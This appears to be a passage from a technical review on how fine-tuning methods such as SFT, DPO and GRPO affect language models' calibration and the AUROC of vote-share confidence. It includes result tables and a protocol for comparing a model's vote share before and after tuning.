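| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.747 |
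| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The combined method raised the average AUROC by 0.049, but ordinary SFT, which doesn't vary the wording, achieved about half that gain. The combined method also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by five to eight points. Varied DPO alone raised the average AUROC by 0.034 and kept TriviaQA accuracy at or above its original level, so it looks like the better choice.

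Fine-tuning can raise AUROC by making the model's old repeated errors detectable or by adding new mistakes that are easy to detect, because each version is scored on its own mistakes. One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that both happen. Before fine-tuning, a model answered nine times that the Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, when the right answer is white. Afterwards, its samples included silver and blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. The disagreement correctly signals an error, but it seems to come from greater confusion about the uniforms rather than better recognition of gaps in the model's knowledge.

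### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

To recover an informative signal, Xie and colleagues add a stage of SFT after reinforcement learning. SFT greatly improved calibration and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 and DPO lowered it to 0.785. Average accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training instead on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%.

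These results concern the probability of a label or of a "Yes" when the model judges its own answer. The training data included examples of such judgements, so SFT trained the model directly on the confidence measure. The experiment doesn't show whether sampled answers would also disagree more when the model is wrong. Training on one chosen solution per question could even make the sampled answers more alike.

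### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Of these remedies, only Lamb and colleagues' fitted temperature has a reported test on vote share. Both Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used a closely related measure, the entropy of grouped answers. BaseCal, token entropy and Xie and colleagues' SFT rely on token probabilities. The difference matters because calibration can improve on one measure while it worsens on another. In Tan and colleagues' tests of Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.16 after SFT to 0.21 after RLVR, while that of semantic entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.19.

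Anyone with access to a model from both before and after tuning can directly measure how tuning changes vote share. This requires a few hundred labelled questions that resemble the intended use and that neither version trained on. The questions shouldn't have been selected because similar models failed on them.

For each question, an evaluator can draw at least 16 samples from each version, with the same temperature, length limit and method of grouping answers. Each version may need its own prompt format, so the evaluator should also record how many responses contain no usable answer. They can then calculate the accuracy of the plurality answer, the average vote share and the AUROC for each version.

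| Accuracy of the vote | Average vote share | AUROC | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises by about the same amount | Steady or higher | The higher share reflects a real improvement. |
| Steady | Rises above accuracy | Steady | The shares are too high but still rank answers as well as before. Labelled questions can correct them. |
| Steady | Rises above accuracy | Falls | The share separates right and wrong answers less well. The user needs more samples or another signal. |
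| Steady | Rises towards accuracy from below | Steady or higher | The original model was underconfident, and tuning has made its share a better estimate. |
| Falls | Rises | Any | Wrong answers win more often. An earlier version may be better for voting. |

The four-group example fits the third row, but its drop in AUROC, from 0.65 to 0.61 with 16 samples, would be hard to detect. If the model answers 100 of 400 questions wrongly, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. The rise in vote share would be obvious with far fewer questions.

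Looking separately at the questions that both versions get wrong also helps, because any rise in vote share there is false confidence. Suppose the average share starts at 0.4 on those questions and at 0.8 on the questions that both versions get right. If the first rises to 0.7, the gap must shrink from 0.4 to 0.3 or less, because the second can't rise above 1.
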